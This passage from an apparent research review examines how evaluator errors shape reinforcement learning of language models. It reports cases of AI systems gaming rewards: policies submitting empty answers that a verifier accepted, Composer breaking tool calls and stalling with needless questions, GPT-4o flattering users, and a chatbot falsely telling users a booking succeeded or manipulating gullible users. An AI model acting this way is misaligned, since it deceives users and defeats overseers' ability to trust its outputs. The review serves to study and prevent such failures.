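Developers usually measure an evaluator's error rates on a fixed set of outputs. When a pipeline learns from the evaluator's verdicts, its outputs change, and the error rates can change with them. A short formula gives a fair estimate of the harm from random errors. But if the model can learn to cause the errors, training can ruin it even when the evaluator performed very well beforehand.

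### How much signal random errors leave

Suppose every output is either right or wrong, so its true reward r is 1 or 0. The evaluator accepts a wrong output with probability a, its false positive rate, and rejects a right one with probability b, its false negative rate. On average, a wrong output then earns a and a right one earns 1 − b. A single formula gives both results:

$$E[\text{reward}] = a + (1 - a - b)\,r$$

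The first term is the same for every output, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. That leaves the true reward multiplied by J = 1 − a − b, which is the difference between the evaluator's acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect evaluator, 0 for a coin toss, and negative for an evaluator that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones.

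Gupta and Joshi report error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems. "Verifier" is the usual name in this research for an evaluator of correctness. The rule checker had a = 0 and b = 0.104, giving J = 0.896. The LLM verifier had a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, giving J = 0.502. If these errors were random, the LLM verifier's signal would be a little over half as strong as the rule checker's.

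GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, σ. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that a right answer's average advantage then exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ. Since σ depends on how many answers the evaluator accepts, the same two verifiers compare differently on easy and hard questions. For large groups, the formula gives these gaps:

| Share of answers that are right | Perfect evaluator | Rule checker | LLM verifier |
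|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.02 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.27 | 1.23 |

On a hard question, few answers are right, and an accurate check makes them stand out. The LLM verifier accepts so many wrong answers that the right ones barely stand out, and its signal is a third as strong as the rule checker's. The rule checker's own errors matter most when nearly every answer is right, because most of its rejections then penalise correct answers.

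Rad and colleagues use the same result to model how the share of wrong answers, p, changes as training goes on:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything except J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Wrong answers eventually disappear if J is positive and become dominant if it is negative. If J is zero, the model drifts randomly. In theory, then, as long as J is positive and the model gets some answers right to begin with, random errors affect how fast it learns but not how good it eventually becomes.

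Their experiments on Python programming showed the predicted switch at J = 0. But training runs are finite, so a model that learns more slowly ends up worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model in these experiments scored 20.8 with accurate rewards. With J at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The lower score with false positives fits the table, since most of this model's answers were wrong.

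One experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so that training on those questions favoured wrong answers. Both error rates were 0.4, which made J 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when every reward was correct. With half of the questions reversed, J was zero and the model didn't learn.

Reward errors harmed some other models more. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions had reversed rewards, although that error rate gives a J of 0.4, which predicts only slower learning. In another of the survey's studies, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model. That study trained each model for a fixed time and penalised it for moving away from its starting point, so models that learned slowly had little chance to catch up.

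### Errors the policy cannot trigger

The formula for J treats all wrong outputs as equally likely to pass. Most real errors are systematic, meaning they depend on a property of the question or output, such as its layout. If the policy can add or remove that property, training can change a, b and J.

Systematic false negatives usually do less harm than systematic false positives, because the model can learn to avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on long sums with decimals. When they made the evaluator reject every correct answer in one common layout, the model stopped using that layout and finished at 85.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with an accurate evaluator.

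A policy can gain from an evaluator's false positives only if it can produce the wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with unit tests that other developers already use. Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 Python exercises. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per exercise, which let some wrong programs through. The other's came from a separate set of about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang ran the comparison five times.

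During training, the copy with the weak tests earned an inflated reward, 8.37 percentage points higher than the other copy's. On exercises that neither copy had practised, marked by the larger set of tests, it scored only 0.20 points lower, and the gap was below 0.75 points with 95% confidence.

The weak tests rewarded some bad code. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, meaning that it passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. Training on those groups could only push the model towards false positives. Only about half of these false positives were really wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, including faults in the larger set. The share of reward going to false positives didn't grow during training. The wrong programs seem to have had little in common that the model could repeat. All 55 programs in the largest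 cluster were different, and the untrained model was already making most of the same kinds of mistake.

Whether a policy can trigger an evaluator's error depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so a stronger model or a longer run might find a pattern they missed. On exercises it hadn't practised and whose original tests were weak, the copy trained on weak tests was 1.6 points behind. This gap could be an early sign of damage, but it came mostly from five exercises, and two other models didn't clearly show the same gap.

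Errors of this kind can also do lasting harm, because a policy learns from wrong answers in the answer key even though it can't affect which questions have them. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own mistakes. The loss grew steadily with the error rate, from 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

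### Errors the policy can trigger

Egashira and colleagues also planted false positives that the policy could trigger easily, by having the evaluator accept any answer that contained a chosen word. They gave the same treatment to two models, with these results on new sums:

| What the evaluator gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
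| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing word A | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing word B | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The model learned to include word A and otherwise kept solving the sums. Soon nearly every answer contained the word and earned full reward, so rewards within the groups no longer differed between right and wrong answers, and learning stopped. Word B belonged to a style of answer in which the model skipped the arithmetic and made up a number. Rewarding the word also rewarded that style, and the model lost the arithmetic skill it had started with.

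The researchers express this difference as a conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs with a given trigger t would receive from a perfect evaluator:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage based on true rewards. If C is positive, the trigger tends to appear with right answers, and exploiting it usually leads to a plateau. If C is negative, the result depends on how common the trigger is at the start. One phrase with a C of −0.13 appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs, and training with it as the trigger ended at 2% accuracy. Another phrase had almost the same C, −0.14, but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The model stopped using it before it became common, and accuracy reached 89%.

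Nobody would have predicted the first result from J. At the start of training, roughly one wrong answer in seven contained the phrase, so J was about 0.86, close to the rule checker's 0.896 on MATH-500. The evaluator that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a lower J, 0.5, but did very little harm.

Removing some of an evaluator's errors can make the final results worse. When the evaluator accepted near misses on only one side of the right value, it let through fewer wrong answers than when it accepted them on either side, but both models finished lower. A one-sided tolerance probably pushes every estimate in the same direction.

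The collapse didn't happen in every experiment. When word B worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, presumably because a right answer then earned twice the average reward of a wrong answer containing the word. A different version of Qwen never produced word B during training, so the error did it no harm. The main pattern held across three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but the experiments used only one type of sum and deliberately simple errors.

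### Rule checkers and model verifiers in mathematics

Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers for maths accept few wrong answers but reject many right ones. They also tested how the choice of verifier affects training, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems. In one run, the reward came from a rule checker alone. In the others, a language model re-examined every answer the rule checker had rejected and could overrule the rejection.

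They tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters in this second role, before and after further training as a verifier. The training improved its results on the usual measures. Among answers the rule checker had rejected, the share of the model's acceptances that were correct rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 49% to 62%.

The tuned model was the better verifier, but training with it produced a worse policy than training with the ordinary model. Averaged over six maths tests, the policy scored 41.0 before training and 55.0 after training with the rule checker alone. Adding the ordinary model to the rule checker raised the score to 57.3, but adding the tuned model raised it only to 55.6.

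To see why, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint, as an estimate of the true reward. The tuned verifier's reward stayed close to GPT-4o's for about 450 steps. Then the verifier's reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's fell steeply, and the policy's test scores collapsed. The policy had begun to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the tuned verifier accepted. The score of 55.6 comes from the best point in the run, so a developer who watched only the training reward and kept the final model would have had a much worse one.

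The same thing happened on a second maths collection and on general science questions, in both cases earlier:

| Training questions | Before training | Rule checker alone | With General-Verifier | With the tuned verifier | Step at which the tuned verifier's reward parts from GPT-4o's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (maths) | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 | about 450 |
| Skywork-OR1 (maths) | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 | about 400 |
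| WebInstruct-Verified (science) | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 | about 200 |

General-Verifier, a model another group had trained to check answers, beat the rule checker on all three collections, and the policy didn't exploit it. Training a model to verify therefore doesn't always make it exploitable. On the science questions, the policy trained with Huang and colleagues' own tuned verifier ended up slightly worse than it was before training.

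The rule checker's false negatives also lowered scores. More compute didn't close its gap of about two points on DeepScaleR, and the gap was 3.6 points on the science questions, where it recognised only 47% of the right answers. But this loss is steady and fairly small, and a developer can predict it by measuring the checker beforehand, whereas the tuned verifier's measurements had been misleading.

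A fourth type of verifier gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and the policy was still improving at the end. Huang and colleagues recommend this type because, they argue, written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to sway the verdict. Their evidence from fixed tests is strong, but their evidence from training comes from a single run.

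### Which flaws a policy finds

The ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model presents a puzzle. When Huang and colleagues gave it deliberately worthless answers, it accepted more than 20% of several kinds, yet the policy never took advantage of this. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* offers an explanation. In it, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that training can reinforce a flawed answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get the flaw's exposure:

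$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy produces it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

Suppose a policy gives one kind of worthless answer 2% of the time and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. A second kind appears 1% of the time, and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives an exposure of 0.012 for the first kind and 0.009 for the second. The policy should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

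Lyu and colleagues tested 14 kinds of flaw in 36 training runs with seven judges. The policy exploited at least one flaw in 12 runs, and the first flaw it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that flaw in six runs, and the policy's own habits alone identified it in two. Flaws with higher exposure also took over sooner, and the wait roughly halved when exposure doubled. The tuned verifier from Huang and colleagues' study accepted the flaws more often than the ordinary model did. On hard problems, the policy exploited the tuned verifier in all three runs, compared with one run in three for the ordinary model.

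Every case of exploitation came from hard problems, where a worthless answer is often the only one in its group that the judge accepts. In a group of eight, a lone accepted answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, compared with about 0.58 for each of six accepted answers. Developers switch to harder training questions as their models improve, and this could expose flaws in the judge that had caused no trouble before.

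The flaws were very rare in the policy's natural behaviour, with 19 cases in 174,760 responses, so the researchers made them more common before training started. In the three runs where they didn't, the policy exploited none of them within 300 steps. The study is good evidence about which of several available flaws a policy will exploit, but it doesn't show how often a policy would find one in ordinary training. Exposure also predicts only which flaw the policy exploits first. In some runs, a second flaw that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

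### Judges with a weakness for style

A worthless answer is easy to recognise on inspection, but judges that score essays or medical advice can have subtler weaknesses, and researchers often can't tell whether a rising score reflects better answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem by adding a known weakness to the scoring. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a fixed bonus if the answer had a particular feature, such as praising itself. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, received only the total as its reward, while the researchers could track the two parts separately.

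Eight runs tested four features on two kinds of task, instruction following and health questions. In six runs, the total kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell, starting as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. In the other two, the policy never learned to earn the bonus.

The policy found features sooner when they already tended to appear in good answers, probably because training was making them more common anyway. This resembles Egashira and colleagues' result for triggers with a positive conditional advantage, but six runs are only enough to suggest a trend.

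The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. On a separate test of health questions, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the rubric alone, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. On instruction following, the scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7. The decline in instruction following did not show up on a general test in which another language model compares answers. There, the self-praising policy scored 10.5, slightly higher than the policy trained on the rubric alone (8.5).

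### More convincing, but no more correct

Even a judge with no odd preferences may be unable to recognise a mistake. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied self-play, where one model answers questions, judges its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and then trains to prefer the answers it accepted. The questions were grade-school maths problems with known solutions, which Zhou used only to measure the model's real accuracy.

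Self-play raised the judge's acceptance rate from 72% to 94%, while real accuracy stayed at about 20%. The wrong answers became shorter and tidier, but their arithmetic was still wrong. In a control run, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the known solutions. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points, and the gap between it and the judge's acceptance rate didn't widen, so the problem lay in the judge's reward.

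J fell during self-play. Before self-play, the judge accepted right answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and afterwards only 6 points more often. The judge's weights were the same in both measurements, but the policy had learned to write wrong answers that looked right. J measured before training is therefore a poor guide to how well the judge will tell right answers from wrong ones in the outputs that training produces.

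The model's accuracy limits how large the illusion can become. If a share c of the answers is right, the judge's acceptance rate exceeds the real accuracy by

$$(1 - c)\,a - c\,b \;\le\; 1 - c$$

because a can't be more than 1. With 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points at most, and here it reached 74. Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning allowed, accuracy was about 84%, the limit was 16 points and the gap was 9. The large figure therefore applies to tasks that a model mostly fails. Refund emails would be fairly safe on this count, while hard research questions would not.

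Adding more judges didn't stop wrong answers from being accepted. Zhou used a panel of three models from different developers and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before self-play and 55% afterwards, which fits Kohli's finding that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Making the judge commit to its own solution before comparing it with the answer cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 72% to 1%. However, this works only if the judge can solve the problem itself.

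The pattern also appeared without any training, when Zhou simply kept the highest-scoring of several drafts.

### A wrong verdict and a wrong criterion

In all the errors so far, an evaluator misapplies its own standard. A criterion can also be wrong in itself, and then even an evaluator that applies it perfectly will reward bad outputs. If the shop's rubric covers only the amount, the number of days and the card, a reply that gets all three right will pass even if they are hidden in two pages of irrelevant or false statements.

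*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a language model explains the decisions of a fixed program. The program allows or blocks requests based on ten features, such as the user's role, and the model has to name the features that caused each decision. Because the program is simple, the researchers could calculate exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score.

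One evaluator in the study rewarded explanations that named enough features to settle the decision. It applied this criterion without error, but extra features never lowered the score, so the policy learned to name more of them. In one late example, it named eight features when three were enough. After training, its explanations scored 0.940 on the evaluator's criterion, but their true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised that score to about 0.87. In all ten repeat runs with other models and settings, the policy trained on the evaluator's criterion ended with a lower true score than one trained on the true score, though the gap varied considerably.

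A criterion can also be too easy to meet. Another evaluator checked only whether the explanation stated the correct decision. Nearly every answer did and earned full marks, so every advantage was zero in 137 of the 150 training steps.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of error on medical and science questions. They trained models against weak and strong judges using the same rubrics, and checked the results with a panel of other models. Gupta and Joshi report that, on the medical rubrics, the weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of the items that an answer had failed and wrongly rejected 6.8% of those it had met, giving a J of 0.829. They also report that the share of newly credited items that were undeserved rose from 39% to 65% during training. This is verdict error, and using a stronger judge removed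 the upward trend.

The answers still got worse. When judges compared them without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions, even though the training had used the strong judge. The trained answers were more complete, but they were also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most rubric items ask whether an answer includes something, so the policy could gain by adding material and lost little by adding errors. A stronger judge applies such a rubric more faithfully, which doesn't help if the rubric leaves out what matters. (The judges without a rubric were also language models, so they may have biases of their own, though the usual bias towards length would have favoured the trained model.)

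Developers can tell whether the judge or the rubric is at fault by having a careful person apply the rubric to some high-scoring outputs. If the person's marks are much lower than the judge's, the judge's verdicts are wrong, and a better judge may help. If the marks agree but the outputs are poor, the rubric needs rewriting.

### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi's survey includes 46 studies that train a model, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters, and several of the main results come from a single run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Llama collapsed at an error rate that Qwen tolerated, which is a reason to expect different results from other models.

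MATH-500 scores may also be unreliable for Qwen models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, while Llama models gained little or got worse. One possible reason is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain this explains.

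The result with 40% of the questions reversed used a related Qwen model and the same test, so it may overstate how well models tolerate random errors. Memory alone can't explain the result, because the same model failed to learn when half the questions were reversed.

The survey found no training studies of verifier errors in agents that work through long tasks with tools. The evidence on these agents comes from audits such as Thaman's, which count the shortcuts that trained models take but don't track how models learn them.

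## Whether real-world success is the right target

In all of those training experiments, a program or a model computed the reward using criteria people had chosen in advance. A company can instead reward its model for what happens after people use the output. Most pipelines exist to produce a real-world result, so this seems to avoid relying on proxies.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) makes the general case for using real-world outcomes as the training target. Silver and Sutton write that language models typically learn from "human prejudgement", in which an expert decides whether an action is good without seeing its results. A health assistant trained this way can't discover advice that works better than experts expect, because the experts would mark it down. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure an action's effects. The health assistant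 could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a recipe writer from whether people enjoyed the cake. The many other possible signals they list include profit, sales and likes.

The software company Cursor, which trains a coding model on its users' behaviour, says a model is less likely to get away with cheating with real users than in a simulated test. The case for learning from real-world consequences rests on three claims: prior judgement limits what training can reward, consequences don't have that limit, and people who depend on the output notice when a model cheats.

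### Where the ceiling comes from

Prior judgement limits some evaluators. If the shop's manager believes that every refund reply should open with an apology, a judge using the manager's rubric will mark down replies that don't, even if customers who receive those replies write back less often. Ads from Meta's AdLlama, which learned from clicks, drew more clicks than ads from a model that had only imitated rewritten ads. This suggests that the clicks contained information the rewriters didn't have.

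But the limit depends on what an evaluator can recognise, not on whether it judges the output before anyone uses it. Two of Silver and Sutton's own examples illustrate this. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program, started with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself and found strategies new to human players. In both cases, a fixed program determined success, and it could confirm a proof or a win that no expert had foreseen.

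By the definitions used so far, these are rule-based checks. They show that training can work without people judging each output, but they are weak evidence about rewards such as sales and likes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems without one, but they expect the next generation to do so.

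Real-world outcomes are also limited as feedback, because people can report only the effects they notice, and a training program can use only the effects that somebody records in time. Someone who eats a cake can say whether it was tasty, but not how eating such cakes for a year will affect their health. Somebody also has to judge in advance which effects count.

Silver and Sutton would let users adjust the choice of signals. A neural network would select and combine signals to suit each user's goal, so "improve my fitness" might lead to a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. Users would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would change the reward accordingly. Silver and Sutton compare this to people revising the goals they set for each other when somebody games them. They add that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment (an AI system that reliably pursues what people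 want).

A reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with much of the original paper's forecast about future AI but strongly disagrees that its authors know, even in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about people's welfare. The original paper's proposal makes user satisfaction the final standard, so it can correct a harmful reward only if the harm makes users dissatisfied.

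### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor makes a code editor in which a model called Composer writes and changes code at the user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they train the model on real use. Composer learns mainly in simulated coding environments, but the person directing it is much harder to simulate than the computer. Training on real users removes the need to simulate them.

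In each round of training, the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer. A program turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) from these interactions into rewards and updates the model's weights. The company then runs the new version through a set of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and releases it if the results show no significant decline. A round takes about five hours, so the company can release several versions a day.

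The speed matters because the feedback then comes from the model the program is updating, or one very close to it. Feedback on an older version would make training harder and, according to Jackson and colleagues, raise the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is so noisy that progress requires large batches. Coding suits this method because users usually respond to a suggested edit within an hour, whereas the Chinese carmaker had to wait 30 days to learn whether a sales lead had bought a car.

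In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post doesn't give the number of users or the margin of error, so it's hard to know how reliable these modest gains are. Kept edits and follow-up messages are probably close to what the reward measured. If so, the tests show that training improved the measures it targeted, but they aren't independent evidence of better code.

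### Two reward hacks in production

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor's training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so those examples received no negative reward. Composer therefore learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and an example with a broken call is discarded and so scores 0. On a task that the model solves 20% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, so breaking the call scores better. The same is true of any task that the model has less than an even chance of solving. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

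The second hack was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are sometimes the right response to a vague request, but the reward never gave Composer a reason to stop asking and start editing. Cursor caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Otherwise, the rate of edits would have fallen steeply.

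Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are a bigger risk in live training but less likely to succeed. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users want to finish their work, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. Their two cases only partly support this. Live use did produce the evidence, but the post doesn't say who noticed the first problem, and the company's monitoring caught the second. In that second case, users were already receiving the needless questions, and their reactions hadn't stopped training from encouraging more of them. Users' reactions can discourage cheating only if users notice it and respond in a way that lowers the reward.

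Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", then raising it improves the model by definition. This is correct, but the condition is hard to meet, and the reward did not meet it during either hack. The condition must also keep holding as the model's outputs change, and a gap in the reward may do no harm until the model learns to exploit it.

A reward can measure what users want accurately and still miss something they need. A programmer may keep an edit because it works, without noticing that it exposes customers' passwords. The log correctly records that the programmer kept the edit, but the edit harms customers who have never used Cursor. Coding is still a fairly favourable case for this kind of feedback, since the user can run the code and often knows enough to judge it.

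### Goodbyes at Meta

In a live test at Meta, a reward hack increased along with users' approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the study whose reward model predicted "Love" reactions well, also used that model in training. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted Love reactions, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

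| Weight on predicted Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a Love reaction when they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one in the training data. The models trained on these reactions became more likely to close conversations and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The third version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

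Most of the extra hearts probably came from a more cheerful tone, which users may well have enjoyed. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on paid annotators' preferences, so it doesn't prove that users were worse off. But choosing by live reactions alone would have favoured the version with the most obvious hack. Those reactions also came from very few people. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

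### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it flatter users. OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the weight given to each reward affects the result. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI points out that these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes involving ChatGPT's memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) in check.

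The evaluations before release disagreed. Offline tests of maths, coding and general behaviour looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the users in the A/B test, who liked the new model, were also more likely to come back daily, according to four OpenAI employees. The *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

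OpenAI plays down the expert testers' doubts somewhat, saying that they hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy in their hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which found the model too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said that the team had set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the A/B results outweighed these concerns.

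OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. Complaints began right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

This lends some support to Cursor's claim, since real users noticed the problem within two days. But the users in the A/B test either hadn't noticed or hadn't minded. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who posted them in public, where the test wouldn't have counted them. People may enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many replies, or they may like it less once they learn that everyone is getting it. The published accounts don't contain enough evidence to tell.

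In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days after the release, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account on 2 May, the company said that problems with a model's personality or honesty could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

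Long-term satisfaction would catch some errors that a quick rating misses. The headphone customer, for example, was pleased with the reply on Monday but unhappy by Friday. But the flattering model had also done well on daily return visits, which are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. The version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company kept it to avoid losing recent gains in maths, science and coding.

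Some users still preferred GPT-4o after OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was less flattering, and some people complained that it was cold. Fortune (2026) reports that users protested again when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and that perhaps 100,000 people still used it every day at that point. Their satisfaction had lasted, but measuring it doesn't show whether it reflected a real benefit or an unhealthy attachment.

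### Sales pitches for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training on competitive success makes a model dishonest. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

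For each product, the model being trained wrote two pitches. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities, who gave their thoughts and chose a pitch. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In a second method, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' thoughts. Finally, GPT-4o looked for misleading or harmful content in messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. The text-feedback method gave these results:

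| Task and model | Gain in win rate over the untrained model | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | +5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

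In one example, the product description for a sports watch case didn't mention the material. The untrained model also left it out, but the trained model added praise for the case's "soft and flexible silicone".

The study's best-known figures are a 6.3% increase in sales and a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales increase is how far the trained model's share of head-to-head choices exceeded the 50% expected from equal pitches. The two figures come from different training runs of Llama. The run that gained 6.3 points produced 5.7% more misleading pitches, while the run that produced 14.0% more gained 5.9 points. The 14.0% rise was from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

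There were too few misleading pitches to explain most of Llama's gain. Even if each of them had won every vote instead of half, the win rate would have risen by only 1.3 points, so most of the improvement must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered honest. Qwen's pitches became more misleading with almost no gain in sales, and Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more readers. Misleading content rose fairly consistently across the other tasks, but the figures don't show that success required it.

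The study simulated all the customers, voters and readers, so it demonstrates an incentive but not what happens in a real market. In El and Zou's one check with people, participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), but they only said which pitch would make them more likely to buy. A real customer who discovers that the watch case isn't silicone can return it and write a bad review, whereas the simulated customers could judge only from the pitches. A company that counted sales after returns would therefore have less reason to mislead than one that counted clicks.

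### Manipulation under user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports more extreme behaviour in small models trained on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returns an error the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded.

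Williams and colleagues then had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. The judge often didn't flag this as harmful. Mixing in ordinary safety training didn't reliably help either, even when it made up as much as three quarters of the data.

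In another task, the chatbot acted as a therapist to users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Only 2% of the users would reward it for encouraging them, and their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and to give everyone else sensible advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

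Language models again played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiments can't measure how many real people would reward it. The results show that even a small number of such users can cause the problem, and that a company looking at average behaviour could miss it.

### Whether the event was good for the person

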